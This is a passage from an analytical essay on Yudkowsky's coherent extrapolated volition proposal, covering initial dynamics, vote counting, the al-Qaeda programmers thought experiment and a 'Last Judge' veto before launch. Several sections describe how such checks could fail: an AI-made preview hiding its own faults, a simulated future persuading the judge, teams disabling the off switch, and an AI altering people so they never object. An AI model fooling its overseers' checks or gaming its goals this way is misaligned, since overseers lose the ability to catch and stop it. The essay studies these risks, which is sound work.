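Renormalization could stop at different places depending on where it starts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70% of people are calm and would want everyone's wishes to count equally, while the other 30% are easily angered and would want angry people's wishes to count for more. The programmers accidentally write an initial dynamic that gives extra weight to strong emotion. The AI then uses that rule to decide, by a simple majority of the weight, whether to keep the rule.

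| How much an angry person counts at the start | Weight for counting everyone equally | Weight for counting anger more | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as a calm person | 70 | 30 | Counts everyone equally |
| Twice as much | 70 | 60 | Corrects the mistake |
| Three times as much | 70 | 90 | Keeps the mistake |

A moderate mistake in the initial dynamic disappears when it writes its successor, but a larger one leads it to write a successor with the same mistake. Asking again which successor to write doesn't help, because the AI gets the same answer each time. Counting everyone equally is the best rule by its own standard, but so is counting angry people three times.

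Yudkowsky saw that this could happen. He suggests that the AI could survey the possible starting points and their endpoints, estimate what humane philosophers would think of them, and choose one if it were obviously best. This would help in some cases, because people who learned that the result depended on an accident of programming might well want a procedure less sensitive to it. But the AI would conduct the survey with the procedure it already has, so the version that triples anger would also triple it when deciding who counts as humane.

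Yudkowsky accepts that several endpoints may remain ("okay. Whatever"), provided they all lead to a Nice Place to Live. He thinks small accidents will shape the future anyway. One might be a bird chirping outside the programmers' window. Another is his reading of Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, after which he says he began thinking about volition. He offers to choose the AI's random starting numbers with thirteen dice and then sell the dice on eBay.

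The bird isn't a very good comparison, because a bird can't predict what its chirping will do. A programmer who could foresee where each starting point led would choose the future by choosing the start. Yudkowsky grants that handing decisions to humanity "is still a decision" and that the programmers have to make it. Nobody else had voted for the initial dynamic. When Yudkowsky announced the essay, he joked that if he heard no objections before the Singularity, "I'll assume the entire human species is okay with this".

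Goertzel considered a compromise between his stable outlooks, in which somebody would build a machine that divided the universe among them, giving each a share in proportion to how likely people were to end up holding it. He saw that this division might be desirable under none of the outlooks, or only under that of the person who ordered it. The division is therefore another endpoint that somebody has to choose, even if it looks fair.

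Hibbard objected to the word "final". He wrote that all of history suggests there is always room for further progress, so a theory of friendliness shouldn't assume a final state. He wanted the AI to go on interacting with humanity instead of computing one collective volition in advance. Yudkowsky used "final" to describe where the definition of volition settles, not the end of history, and he didn't expect people to use the procedure forever. But the objection still has some force, because the initial dynamic doesn't require its successor to keep asking people what they want, although people could choose one that does.

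### Predictions that change the future

Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to look ahead and check whether anything people do now threatens something they will later value. But the AI's own actions would be one of the main forces shaping that future, so what it should do depends on what people will value, which in turn depends on what it does. He was still looking for an order of calculation that would keep this loop from running forever.

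Suppose the AI can help people live in quiet villages or in crowded cities. If villagers would come to love villages and city people would come to love cities, people would approve of whichever plan the AI chose, so it can't use their approval to choose between them. If villagers would long for the city and city people for the village, people would regret whichever plan it chose, which is the same muddle as in the wish for a banana, but across a whole civilization.

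The AI could break the loop by always using the same judges. It would estimate what people alive today would choose if they knew how both plans turned out, and it wouldn't count preferences that its own plan had created, just as the objection to the murder pill doesn't count preferences the pill would create. But people today might underestimate how bad village life would be, while the villagers would know. The judges should probably hear from the villagers without giving them a vote.

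Yudkowsky's essay doesn't settle this, though one of his promises seems to give weight to the later people's own reactions: "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now." An AI that followed this promise too literally could avoid changing the rules by altering people so that they never screamed.

Goertzel's repeated extrapolations deliberately create a loop by having people study each result. He noted that if the first machine were correct, the later ones should agree with it. But he also pointed out that the series covers only futures in which people build such machines, which may be a small share of all possible futures.

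### Handing over to the successor

Before the AI replaces itself, it should check that its successor will do what people decided. Hibbard also objected to the institute's planned proof that an AI's goal would stay fixed, arguing from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that any such proof system leaves some true statements unprovable. He added the physicist Roger Penrose's argument that a machine based on a consistent system must be less capable than humans.

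Most logicians reject Penrose's argument, and the existence of some unprovable truths doesn't mean that this one is unprovable. Gödel's work does raise a related difficulty, though, because he also showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. An AI that accepted only successors whose reasoning it could prove sound would have to reject any successor that reasoned from the same assumptions it did. It would need to accept some weaker assurance.

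Even a perfect handover would leave open how the successor would deal with mistakes. Yudkowsky designed the initial dynamic to determine what should replace it, but its successor could be like a constitution with no procedure for amendment. If the initial dynamic chose such a successor because it had extrapolated people's volitions slightly wrong, no process would remain to reconsider the choice.

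## The al-Qaeda programmers: the design goals behind the proposal

The initial dynamic asks people what should replace it, but the programmers have to choose the initial dynamic without asking anyone. Yudkowsky lists seven aims for that choice:

1. Defend humans, the future of humankind, and humane nature.
2. Leave room for moral growth.
3. Don't leave humankind regretting the programmers' choice for the rest of eternity.
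4. Don't hijack the destiny of humankind.
5. Don't give people alive today a motive to fight over the initial dynamic.
6. Keep humankind ultimately in charge of its own destiny.
7. Help people.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed these aims in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He thought three of them rested on the same point, that any explicit list of rules for being humane and helpful would have consequences its writers didn't intend. The smiley faces and the Ten Commandments illustrate that point. The other four aims, about moral growth, hijacking, fighting and staying in charge, need separate arguments. Yudkowsky makes the most elaborate of these using a hypothetical group of al-Qaeda programmers.

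### Practice X and the ancient Greeks

Yudkowsky uses X to mean a common practice that people may one day see as a crime, as they came to see slavery. Besides school and caged chimpanzees, his guesses include buying mass-manufactured tools and living without "sandestins", the magical servants in Jack Vance's fantasy stories. He seems to be partly joking, but better guesses wouldn't solve the problem. The programmers could write a rule against X if they knew what it was, but they need an AI that can find X even though none of them has thought of it.

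On Arbital, Yudkowsky later asks what the ancient Greeks should have done if they had been the ones to program a superintelligence. Left to themselves, he imagines, they would have told it to pursue glorious deaths in battle. He assumes that they are clever enough to notice that people sometimes change their minds, and that they could be wrong themselves. The easy ways out still don't work:

- They could tell the AI to do whatever is right, but that gives it nothing to calculate until somebody says what question the word "right" stands for.
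- They could let the AI's values change over time, but not every change is an improvement.
- They could tell it to move towards better values, such as those of a modern democracy, but then they would already have to know the answer.

Yudkowsky's solution is to specify which kinds of change count as progress, such as learning new facts, without specifying where they lead. A Greek who changed in these ways might stop wanting everyone to die in battle.

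He might also learn exactly what battle is like and admire it even more. The Greeks' AI would then build a world that they would consider progress but that would horrify us. The result also depends on whom the Greeks included. Their slaves could have told them immediately what was wrong with slavery, but if the Greeks had extrapolated only free men, they might have taken much longer to find out.

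The utilitarian blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, uses the ancient Egyptians to argue against locking in present values. Keeping values roughly the same over a very long time would be like letting the Egyptians force theirs on every later society. If values change and nobody guides them, the ones that survive will probably be the ones that spread most efficiently, which needn't be good. Bentham's Bulldog's candidate for X is the suffering of wild animals, which make up almost all the beings that can suffer. Hardly anyone takes their suffering into account, mostly because people haven't thought about it rather than because they've decided it doesn't matter.

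Yudkowsky could accept all of this, but Bentham's Bulldog would also hand most important decisions to AIs that are good at moral philosophy, once people have strong evidence that those AIs are safe. The AIs should follow any moral truths they discover. If no moral truths exist, they should look for a compromise among the views people would hold after ideal reflection, which is close to coherent extrapolated volition. The search for moral truths runs into the Greeks' problem, because somebody has to judge whether the AIs are good at philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog suggests surveying professional philosophers as one test. Aristotle argued that some people are slaves by nature, so an AI that opposed slavery might have failed a survey of Greek philosophers.

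Handing decisions to AIs could also lock in the AIs' values. Bentham's Bulldog replies that people have kept harmful institutions for very long periods too. He wants a legal procedure for taking power back from the AIs, at least if the handover happens early. Yudkowsky's initial dynamic doesn't guarantee such a procedure.

### If an enemy were writing the AI

People sometimes asked Yudkowsky what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers wrote an AI. He answered that it would fill the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an, just as a well-meaning team's AI might fill it with smiley faces. He thought well-meaning researchers with venture capital were much more likely to build one first, and that arguing about terrorists distracted people from that risk.

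He then takes the question more seriously and imagines terrorists who could solve the technical problems. They would have to be unusually careful and notice their own mistakes. They still want to destroy Israel and the United States and to subordinate women to men, but they think of themselves as good people and are afraid of ruining the future of Islam through their own error.

One of them proposes a thought experiment. Suppose that an atheistic American Jew, a description that fits Yudkowsky, were writing a superintelligence. What advice would keep even him from ruining the future of Islam? The argument goes roughly like this:

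1. The terrorists may be making deep mistakes that they can't see. They therefore want advice that would rescue somebody who is deeply mistaken, as they think the atheist is.
2. Telling him to study the Qur'an and carry it out is useless, because he would never do it.
3. He might accept advice that he would want the terrorists to follow as well.
4. They therefore advise him not to trust his present self, but to work out what he would want if he knew more, thought faster and so on.
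5. They worry that his mistakes go too deep for this, so they want him to include other people. He would refuse to include only Muslims, so they tell him to include everyone.
6. Only about a quarter of the world is Muslim. They therefore tell him to extrapolate to medium distance, even against people's muddled objections, because they expect everyone to have accepted Islam by then.
7. They follow the same advice themselves.

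Neither side knows what to recommend about wishes too distant for anyone to understand. Yudkowsky thinks both would leave that question to people's medium-distance wishes.

Yudkowsky also asks what he would tell terrorists who were writing a superintelligence and sincerely didn't want to ruin it, and he follows that advice himself. This rules out some tempting additions to his own design, such as a list of rights, because the terrorists would object to his list as he would object to theirs. He also wouldn't want them to pick a council of wise men to decide for everybody, although he thinks even that might turn out all right if the AI extrapolated the wise men.

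Yudkowsky uses a similar test on Dennis, a man who thinks it would be fair for him to own the world. People sometimes brought up Dennis to show that no procedure could seem fair to everyone. Yudkowsky invites the people who raise this example to advise him, but says he will first delete their own names from the advice. Somebody who can't ask for the world for themselves has little reason to recommend giving it to Dennis. This answers people who argue on Dennis's behalf, but it wouldn't stop Dennis if he had his own AI.

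### What the terrorists have to believe

To take the first five steps, the terrorists need only caution and some realism about what an enemy will accept. The sixth step also requires them to expect that Islam will win. If they thought well-informed people would all become atheists, following the seventh step would mean building an AI that might end Islam.

They might still go ahead if they took such a result as evidence that they were wrong. A believer who thinks there are good grounds for Islam might say that well-informed people would recognize those grounds, and that if they didn't, the grounds weren't good. Another might think that people can't find the truth without God's help, however long they reflect. If humanity rejected Islam after fifty more years of thought, he would see this only as proof of human weakness and would have no reason to accept the advice.

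Yudkowsky seems to expect that everyone will "end up as atheists", and he hopes the terrorists will go on thinking of "Islam triumphant" so that they aren't tempted to interfere. The two sides can therefore agree partly because at least one of them is wrong about the result. (Whether anyone should look at the result before launch is the next case.)

Whether a side should prefer extrapolation to a fight for control of the AI depends on its power as well as its confidence in extrapolation. Suppose, for illustration, that each side thinks it has a 90% chance of getting its way through extrapolation and a 50% chance of winning the fight. Both should prefer extrapolation, even though their two 90% estimates can't both be right. But a side with a 95% chance of winning should prefer to fight, unless the damage or the fear of its own mistakes outweighs the five-point difference.

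Yudkowsky asks whether AI projects would have anything left to fight over once you exclude the Dennises and the teams that never doubt themselves. "I honestly don't know," he writes. He thinks the remaining teams would agree that they didn't know, and could agree not to care in the meantime.

### Two physicists and the mass of the electron

On Arbital, Yudkowsky gives a less violent version of the argument. A physicist called Millikan correctly believes that an electron weighs 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams, and his rival Nannikan believes it weighs 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴ grams. Neither wants an AI that assumes the other's figure. A compromise of 9.1 × 10⁻³¹ grams wouldn't satisfy either man, because Millikan would think it a thousand times too small and Nannikan a thousand times too large.

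They could still agree to give the AI the rules of probability and a preference for simple explanations, and let it work out the mass from the evidence, even though they expect different answers. Yudkowsky admits that agreeing is easier before the AI has produced an answer, or if it never tells them.

Bostrom makes the same point with a member of the Afghan Taliban and a Swedish humanist. Neither would be happy with a compromise that let girls go to school only up to ninth grade, but both might be happy for humanity's extrapolated volition to decide, because each can hope for a complete victory. The Taliban member expects people to accept his religion once they have studied scripture without prejudice, and the humanist expects them to accept her principles.

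The comparison with physics is limited because moral disagreements might not have a single answer. An electron has a mass whatever physicists think, and Nannikan would have to concede if he saw good enough measurements. Yudkowsky accepts that different people probably don't all have the same moral question in mind, so Alice and Bob might expect their extrapolated volitions to disagree.

In that case he relies on their need for allies. If Alice wants other people to support an AI that follows her extrapolated volition rather than Bob's, she has to convince them that hers is more likely to match theirs. If she can do that, he asks, why not just extrapolate everyone? He calls extrapolating everyone a "Schelling point", an option people settle on because they expect others to do the same. For example, two people who lose each other at a railway station might both go to the main clock. He adds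 that people could commit to the plan now, so that whoever builds the AI later sticks to it.

### Who still has a reason to fight

A reader commenting on Arbital doubts that equal weight for everyone now alive is such an obvious meeting point. Other people would propose:

- weighting people by the influence they have now, which would suit the rich;
- including every creature that the AI could plausibly extrapolate;
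- including every human who has ever lived, which might suit a traditionalist;
- including the people who would have existed in future generations, which might suit someone with many children.

The reader also argues that equal weights don't serve the goal of preventing conflict. The natural way to prevent it is to give each person enough influence that they have no incentive to break the agreement. Equal weights would instead take away most of the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, the people best able to build or stop an AI.

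Yudkowsky defends limiting the extrapolation base to living humans. He argues that people's extrapolated wishes could expand the base later but might not be able to undo an expansion. If other mammals were included, for instance, their extrapolated wishes might be very strange and might outvote everyone else's. Animals and dead people also can't protest being left out. If the AI leaves out the physicist Leo Szilard, who died in 1964, he "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us".

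But young children and tribes that have never heard of AI can't do much to protest either, and Yudkowsky includes them. He says that ignoring powerless living people seems more like something a jerk would do, that they will be there in the future the AI creates, and that their relatives might take offence. Some of these reasons are about fairness and others are about avoiding trouble. The two conflict over how much influence to give Fred on the Islets and a rich investor. Programmers who cared only about avoiding trouble would give the investor a lot and Fred none, since Fred can't cause any trouble, but Yudkowsky gives them one vote each.

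The investor might accept this if, like Bostrom's humanist, he expects everyone to come to share his view of what is good. Dennis wouldn't, because he can't expect humanity to agree that he should own everything. The proposal might reduce the motive to fight among groups that would cooperate if they could trust their rivals to do the same. These groups need terms simple enough for everyone to recognize, and one vote each is about as simple as terms get. A sceptic would overlook them in arguing that the plan is useless because groups that already respect other people's wishes won't fight anyway and groups that don't won't agree to it. But the proposal wouldn't remove the motive to fight for people who expect to win and want the result mainly for themselves.

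### How to get a trillion votes

Giving everyone an equal vote also requires counting people, and in 2010 the computer engineer Wei Dai described a way to cheat the count. In his story, set in 2045, the Singularity Institute is a week away from starting coherent extrapolated volition. Dr. Evil is losing the race to build machine intelligence, but he can copy a human brain into a computer, so he makes a trillion copies of himself. He gives each copy a slightly different experience to make it harder to dismiss them all as one person. The copies are otherwise almost identical, so he can compress them into little storage. The other eight billion or so people now have less than 1% of the vote.

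The AI could count nearly identical minds as one person. But then ordinary people who think alike would also lose votes, and a few eccentrics could count for as much as millions of people with similar views. It could instead exclude copies, but a copy that thinks and feels like a person seems to have as good a claim to a vote as anyone who was born.

The programmers could also count only people who were alive on some past date. Dr. Evil then couldn't gain anything by copying himself, though groups that had large families before that date would keep their advantage. The programmers would also have to count people who died after the date, or Dr. Evil could get the same result by killing everyone who disagreed with him. Including the dead would make the AI's work harder, because it can't examine their brains.

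If the "existing humans" in Yudkowsky's extrapolation base are those who exist when the AI starts, people have a reason to change the population before then to influence the result. Announcing a future date would make this worse by letting everyone know how long they had.

### When people vote for themselves

Yudkowsky wants to keep humankind in charge, and he expects direct votes to replace the AI's estimates of people's volitions once their decisions match those volitions. He doesn't think this needs a special rule. Suppose Fred now votes against his own volition on thirty questions out of a hundred. If he learns enough to reduce that to one, the AI can find out what he wants by counting his vote.

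The proposal is weak here because the AI measures the gap using its own estimate of Fred's volition. If the estimate is wrong and Fred is right, the AI will take his vote as a sign that he isn't ready. A father would create the same problem if he promised to let his daughter manage her money as soon as she agreed with him about how to spend it. Yudkowsky also thought that the AI might do better not to explain itself, so Fred might never learn why he had to wait.

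The switch to voting isn't guaranteed either, because the initial dynamic might replace itself with something other than a vote. If people's extrapolated wishes favoured a permanent guardian, humankind would be in charge of its destiny only in the sense that it had chosen the guardian.

Samantha Atkins, the reader who had suggested following the wise, objected that the AI would still be an alien "gift" that fixed what people couldn't, and asked why humanity shouldn't improve itself instead. Yudkowsky replied that he wanted to give people "a breathing space to grow up". Because humans would have built the AI to fix things, he counted this as humanity solving its own problems, if only "on a highly abstract level". Anyone who wanted to hold somebody morally responsible for the fix could blame the institute and its donors. He admitted that responsibility for the AI's particular choices would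 be hard to trace before direct voting, because perhaps no human would have intended them. This is a real drawback, because it would be harder to hold anyone accountable for a bad choice than it is to vote out legislators who pass a bad law.

Bentham's Bulldog thinks it is a mistake to keep people in charge. People who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely stop eating it, so people who took advice from a wise AI but made the final decisions would probably ignore the advice that mattered most. Giving them a veto would be like letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves.

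The chess comparison depends on both sides wanting the same thing. Carlsen and the beginner both want to win, and the end of the game will show whether the veto was a mistake. If people overruled an AI about how to treat wild animals, there might be no later result that both sides would accept as settling the question. In Yudkowsky's plan, the AI steps back as people's judgment improves, so they wouldn't remain beginners, but the plan still relies on the AI to judge when they have improved enough.

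## The Last Judge: one person's yes or no on the outcome

The plan so far depends on the AI correctly estimating what people would want. If the estimate were wrong, the AI might not notice, and people might be unable to stop it once it had started. Yudkowsky worries about a procedure that "works as designed, but not as planned" and harms people, though he notes that this could happen with any goal for an AI.

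One precaution before launch is to have the AI predict what would happen if it went ahead. The programmers would check the prediction themselves or appoint one person, whom Yudkowsky calls the Last Judge, to check it for them. They would choose the judge for "tolerance and broad-mindedness", and the judge would answer only 1 for yes or 0 for no.

Yudkowsky didn't commit to having a Last Judge. He thought a finished theory of Friendly AI would probably show whether the project needed one, and he warned that a judge would be hard to set up safely. He said the problem deserved its own essay, which he might not have time to write.

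### Off switches and steering wheels

A judge who can only say yes or no can't reshape the future to suit their own wishes. Suppose the judge could also ask for changes, and on seeing a future in which nobody owns anything, asked the AI to keep private property. The AI would make the change and show the judge the new version, and the judge would ask for something else. After a few hundred requests, the future would suit the judge very well, and everyone else's wishes would hardly matter.

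Yudkowsky's rule is "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." He thinks programmers who adjusted the AI while it was extrapolating humanity would be taking over the world, even if they meant well. But nobody can force them to build something they want no part of. They can stop work they have begun, vote as a team to shut the AI down, or leave the decision to a judge. When Christian Rovner, a libertarian, worried about coercion, the judge was the main protection Yudkowsky could offer him.

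The AI can't start until the judge says yes, so it stays off if the judge is confused or can't decide. After the launch, neither the judge nor the programmers have any special power over the AI.

### An American of 1800 sees the year 2000

Yudkowsky also argues against any veto, starting with the question of whether the past should be able to overrule the future. He imagines showing Americans in 1800 the America of 2000, including *The Matrix* and the dancers on MTV. Some would be horrified that the federal government had forced every state to accept a few people's opinion that black people were people. The abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but even most of them would recoil from marriages between black and white people, and might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led to such marriages.

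Yudkowsky concludes that something about a good future is guaranteed to horrify us, because people will go on improving their ideas of what is good. His guesses include the end of private property and everyone's mind being moved into a computer, whether they like it or not. Some of his other guesses are much more shocking, but he isn't recommending any of these changes.

If good futures would horrify the judge too, that horror is only weak evidence that something has gone wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bad future is certain to horrify the judge and a good one has a 95% chance of doing so. A judge who thought the two equally likely and was then horrified should raise the probability of a bad future only from 50% to about 51%. A judge who said no to every horrifying future would stop almost every good AI.

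But some failures are easy to recognize. A visitor from 1800 might not understand a nightclub, but could tell it apart from a solar system full of tiny smiley faces with nobody alive in it. A judge who only had to catch such failures could be useful without being wise. Yudkowsky sometimes seems to have this smaller job in mind, as when he says the judge should check that the answer makes sense. At other times he expects the judge to settle hard moral questions, and the 1800 example is a much stronger objection to that role.

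The case depends on whom you ask. An enslaved woman in 1800 would probably have found a lot to like about the year 2000. Yudkowsky also chose a change that his readers consider an improvement. If slavery had spread to every state by 2000, the abolitionists would have been right to be horrified.

### Seeing that it works

Yudkowsky counters the argument from 1800 with a general safety rule, roughly not to trust anything "until you see that it works better than you do". The rule covers moral principles and information as well as code. It also covers combinations, because parts that you trust separately may fail together.

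Yudkowsky wouldn't launch the AI until he had verified that it was significantly better than its programmers at checking whether an AI like itself works sensibly. The programmers could test this by planting faults in a design and seeing whether the AI found more of them than they did, though this would only test for faults that people can think of.

The best reason to keep a human judge once the AI had passed is that the judge and the AI would make different mistakes. If the programmers had given the AI a wrong idea of what people want, it could be excellent at checking that a design matched the wrong idea. The judge's ideas about what people want wouldn't have come from the programmers. The objection is that a worse checker would be overruling a better one, and Yudkowsky gives Friendly AI programmers the opposite rule, that they should never act without letting "some humane higher intelligence"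 veto the act.

### The bereft parents

Yudkowsky's hardest example for a judge continues the case of the super-infants. In it, people's extrapolated wishes are for babies to develop in their own way, without having to become human adults. The judge sees the "weeping and bereft parents", reads wise philosophical justifications, and has to decide whether to shut down the AI.

The grief doesn't prove that the change is bad, since many parents in 1800 would have wept over a child's marriage that we would celebrate. But the babies can't speak for themselves, and the change may be impossible to reverse.

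The extrapolation already includes people who share the judge's horror and predicts that they would change their minds, so the judge needs to know why. Their change of mind counts in favour of the AI's plan if they would learn something new about what the super-infants' lives are like, but against it if they would simply stop caring so much about their children. The judge might be able to find out by asking which facts the philosophers' arguments depend on, but the arguments may be too difficult to follow.

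If the judge wrongly says no, the programmers may be able to try again, but a wrong yes may be impossible to undo. So a judge could reasonably refuse without being sure that the philosophers were mistaken. But a good future might contain a dozen things that seem as bad as this, and a judge who refused over every serious doubt would be back to refusing everything.

Yudkowsky doesn't say what the judge should do. He doesn't expect this future, "in exact proportion to how much I don't want it to happen", but adds that if he wrote down ten such questions, he wouldn't get all ten right.

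### Three tries

If the judge says no, the programmers could try a different starting point. Yudkowsky suggests extrapolating an idealized generic human instead of humanity, perhaps with an initial push towards altruism or "transpersonal philosophy", which looks beyond the individual self. He also suggests the imaginary civilization of unusually nice people.

Yudkowsky allows about three tries, because three is "the traditional number". Choosing among three equally likely possibilities takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, so he says the programmers would have 1.6 bits of influence over the future. Sixteen tries would give them log₂ 16, or 4 bits. He uses the term gerrymandering, which normally means drawing electoral boundaries to favour a party, for flipping through versions until one suits you.

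The number of tries matters because a biased judge can keep rejecting versions until one suits them. Suppose a judge will accept only a future dominated by their own religion, and each version independently has a 10% chance of producing one. With three tries, the judge has a 27% chance of getting such a future, but with sixteen the chance is 81%.

The figure of 1.6 bits understates the programmers' influence because it covers only the choice among the three versions, which they also write. Giving a generic human a push towards altruism builds in their idea of altruism, a kind of tinkering that Yudkowsky forbids in the original design. The programmers would have more power over the second and third versions than over the first, even though the judge gets only one bit each time.

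Yudkowsky doesn't want anyone to treat the extra tries as routine. He says a failure on the first try means the programmers demanded too little of themselves and should rethink their whole strategy, and anyone who needs more than three tries is incompetent, even if they save the human species. But he thinks it might be better to go on despite complaints about gerrymandering than to give up and let humanity die.

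That last remark conflicts with his claim that a "no" before launch leaves humanity "no worse off than before". The claim is true if the alternative is never having built the AI, but more than 100,000 people die every day, and other teams might finish a worse AI in the meantime. A judge who knew this would be under pressure to say yes.

### The Greeks who look and the Greeks who don't

According to the later account on Arbital, looking at the outcome in advance adds safety but also tempts people to change it. In its example, the ancient Greeks write a program to extrapolate their volition, look at the result before running it, and are horrified to see a future without glorious deaths in battle. If they changed the result, they would defeat the purpose of asking what they would want if they knew more.

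The Greeks could also resist temptation by refusing to look. But if their program has a fault that appears only when a superintelligence runs it, the superintelligence turns their world into paperclips. If they looked, they could stop this, and perhaps use what they saw to train the program better.

Arbital suggests having one person look at the outcome and return a 1 or a 0, with no other information reaching the programmers if the answer is 0. For example, a volunteer could sit in a room with explosives that go off if they answer 0. The programmers would know that something was wrong with the future, but not what. If the volunteer objected that it lacked glorious deaths in battle, the programmers wouldn't know to put them back.

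The explosives give the judge a strong reason to say yes. A brave volunteer might still say no to a world of paperclips, but someone with only mild doubts about the future would have to die to say no. Three tries might also need three judges. Locking the judge away for life instead would remove some of this pressure, but the programmers would then be tempted to ask what the judge saw.

Secrecy also prevents the programmers from learning much from a "no". They wouldn't know whether the AI was about to kill everybody or to abolish private property. In the first case they should look for a fault in the code, but in the second there may be no fault. Yudkowsky wants them to rethink their whole strategy after a "no", but they would have to do so without knowing what had failed. The judge could instead have three possible answers: "yes", "no, because people are dead or there is nothing I recognize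 as a life", and "no, for another reason". The programmers would then learn a little more, but not how to get a future they liked.

Bostrom discusses the same question in *Superintelligence* under the name "ratification". He thinks a preview could reveal a design error while people could still scrap the code, but he also sees disadvantages. His Taliban member and Swedish humanist could agree to extrapolation because each expected to win, and a preview would show at least one of them that they had lost. People might also reject a future that required large moral sacrifices from them, or prefer one that fitted their present ideas and left no room for surprises. He still thinks it would be prudent to look if possible. He would give the reviewer a simple veto and cancel the project after a few refusals, which is close to Yudkowsky's three tries.

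Bostrom's first disadvantage applies even if only one person looks at the outcome. If everyone knows the judge is a devout Muslim, they can infer something about the future of Islam from a "yes". But by then the AI would be starting, so it would be too late for the other side to withdraw.

### What the judge would see

Nobody can show a person the whole future, so somebody has to choose what to show. In Bostrom's version, a separate AI, which only answers questions, predicts what the planned AI would do. This separate AI could show the reviewer pictures, statistics about how many people there are and how well they live, and biographies of people chosen at random. It could also point out things the reviewer hadn't thought to ask about.

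If the AI under test makes the preview itself, the preview may hide the AI's faults. For example, an AI that has learned to count every smiling face as a happy person would produce statistics showing a solar system full of very happy people. Pictures of the people, or the kind of random biography that Bostrom describes, would help the judge more because they depend less on the AI's definition of happiness. A separate AI making the preview wouldn't share every fault, but its builders would have to verify it too, and the same team might make the same mistake twice.

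Much of the future would depend on decisions that the AI was supposed to leave to people. The judge might therefore see a range of futures, some good and some terrible, and would have to decide how much risk was acceptable. If the AI's models of people mustn't be conscious, the judge could see only approximations of the people in those futures, including any weeping parents.

Looking at the outcome may also be dangerous. Arbital warns that a simulated future could contain things that hack the mind of anyone who sees them. Fifty years of simulated culture could produce a very persuasive song or slogan, and the judge would be the first living person to encounter it. The sealed room stops a horrified judge from telling the programmers what to change, but it doesn't help if the judge comes to love a terrible future, because the judge will then answer 1 and the AI will start.

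### A wrong future with good arguments

A bad future needn't hack anyone's mind to be persuasive. Armstrong (2013), in *Mahatma Armstrong*, describes how his own extrapolated volition might go wrong through a series of changes, each of which he would choose at the time:

1. Armstrong 1 wants to be more altruistic and value other people more.
2. Armstrong 2 makes himself perfectly altruistic towards humans and cares more about animals.
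3. Armstrong 3 sees no reason to prefer humans, so he cares equally about all sentient creatures.
4. Armstrong 4 finds the idea of sentience unclear and arbitrary, so he cares more about all living things.
5. Armstrong 5 finds the boundary of life unclear too, because of things like viruses, so he decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty.
6. Armstrong 6 thinks anything can be beautiful to the right observer, so he values everything.
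7. Armstrong 7 notices that animals eat one another and destroy valuable rocks. He decides to destroy all life and keep the remaining objects in a world where nothing changes.

A judge who saw Armstrong 7's world would reject it immediately, because everyone is dead. But if the process had stopped at Armstrong 4, the judge might see a thriving world that made large sacrifices for moss. The judge might then read the arguments that led there and agree with each one.

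Armstrong imagines an objector telling him to accept these values because he would reach them by a path he wanted to follow. He answers that, now that he knows where the path leads, he must change it. His answer describes the purpose of a Last Judge well. The abolitionist of 1800 who sees a mixed marriage and doubts abolition is also reasoning this way.

Lukas Gloor, commenting on Armstrong's post, made a similar comparison to an eighteenth-century white man who rejects rights for black people because rights for women would come next. Gloor agreed that Armstrong 7's world would show that something had gone wrong, but only because of the bad reasoning at each step. He thought Armstrong 1 should have no vote on the result until he had gone through all the arguments.

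It matters whether the judge sees the arguments. A judge who sees only the result will probably reject some good futures for being strange, while one who follows every argument may be talked into a bad future. Armstrong says that under torture he could probably be made to accept any values at all, so agreement at the end of a process doesn't show that the process was good. It would probably be best for the judge to see the result first, write down any objections, and then read the arguments to see which objections they answer. This doesn't guarantee the right decision, but it makes it harder for a long argument to change the judge's mind without the judge noticing.

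Another commenter on Armstrong's post considered letting the AI refuse the first change to a person whenever that person, as they are now, would object to where it eventually led. Everyone would then be the Last Judge of their own extrapolation. But the commenter recognized that a deeply racist person would never accept a non-racist version of himself.

Yudkowsky replied half-jokingly to Armstrong that he would show the AI the seven steps as an example of what not to do, and it would ask which step was the first forbidden one and what general rule forbade it. A judge's 0 has the same limitation, since it rejects the whole future without showing where the reasoning went wrong.

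### Who appoints the judge, and who obeys

The programmers appoint the judge, so they decide who counts as tolerant, although Yudkowsky wouldn't let them decide who counts as wise. Choosing a judge is less dangerous than choosing who is wise, because the judge can only stop the AI. But the programmers could still pick somebody who would reject any future they disliked.

Yudkowsky's hypothetical al-Qaeda programmers might sincerely choose a cleric with a reputation for tolerance as the judge, and he might still refuse a world in which everyone had become an atheist. Yudkowsky would advise them to set up a lot of safeguards, but would sternly warn them against checking whether humanity had followed Islam. By his own rule, he should follow the same advice and not choose a judge who shared his opinions.

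Several judges from different cultures would make the choice fairer, but giving each of them a veto would make it very hard to launch anything. If each judge had a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a good future, independently of the others, ten judges would reject it 89% of the time. A majority vote would avoid this, though the majority could then overrule the one judge who had noticed something terrible. (A panel of extrapolated people, which Yudkowsky proposed later, comes up in the next case.)

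The programmers must also obey the judge. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* is mostly about giving the off switch to an extrapolated person, but it describes some failures that would also affect a living judge. Reckless people might remove the switch because they were sure their goal for the AI was right. Sensible people might disable it after it had stopped several launches, if they thought it was faulty and feared a rival was about to launch something worse. The case of 1800 makes this second failure more likely, because a team that expects a good future to horrify the judge already has an excuse for ignoring a "no".

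A judge may also do harm by stopping the failures they can recognize. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* compares the switch to a seat belt, which is dangerous for a driver who thinks it protects against everything, and to brakes, which can prevent a crash and let the driver reach somewhere much worse. A judge who can recognize a dead solar system but not a cruel one would stop the launches that would have killed everybody. After the programmers fixed those faults, the judge might approve an AI that works perfectly and does something terrible.

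## A selfish majority and a malicious one per cent

An AI could estimate everyone's volition correctly and still do something terrible, because that might be what people would want. A Last Judge could only refuse to launch such an AI. Yudkowsky considered other options for the builders in 2004 and later on Arbital, where he proposed giving the people behind the project a vote of their own.

### The eighty per cent

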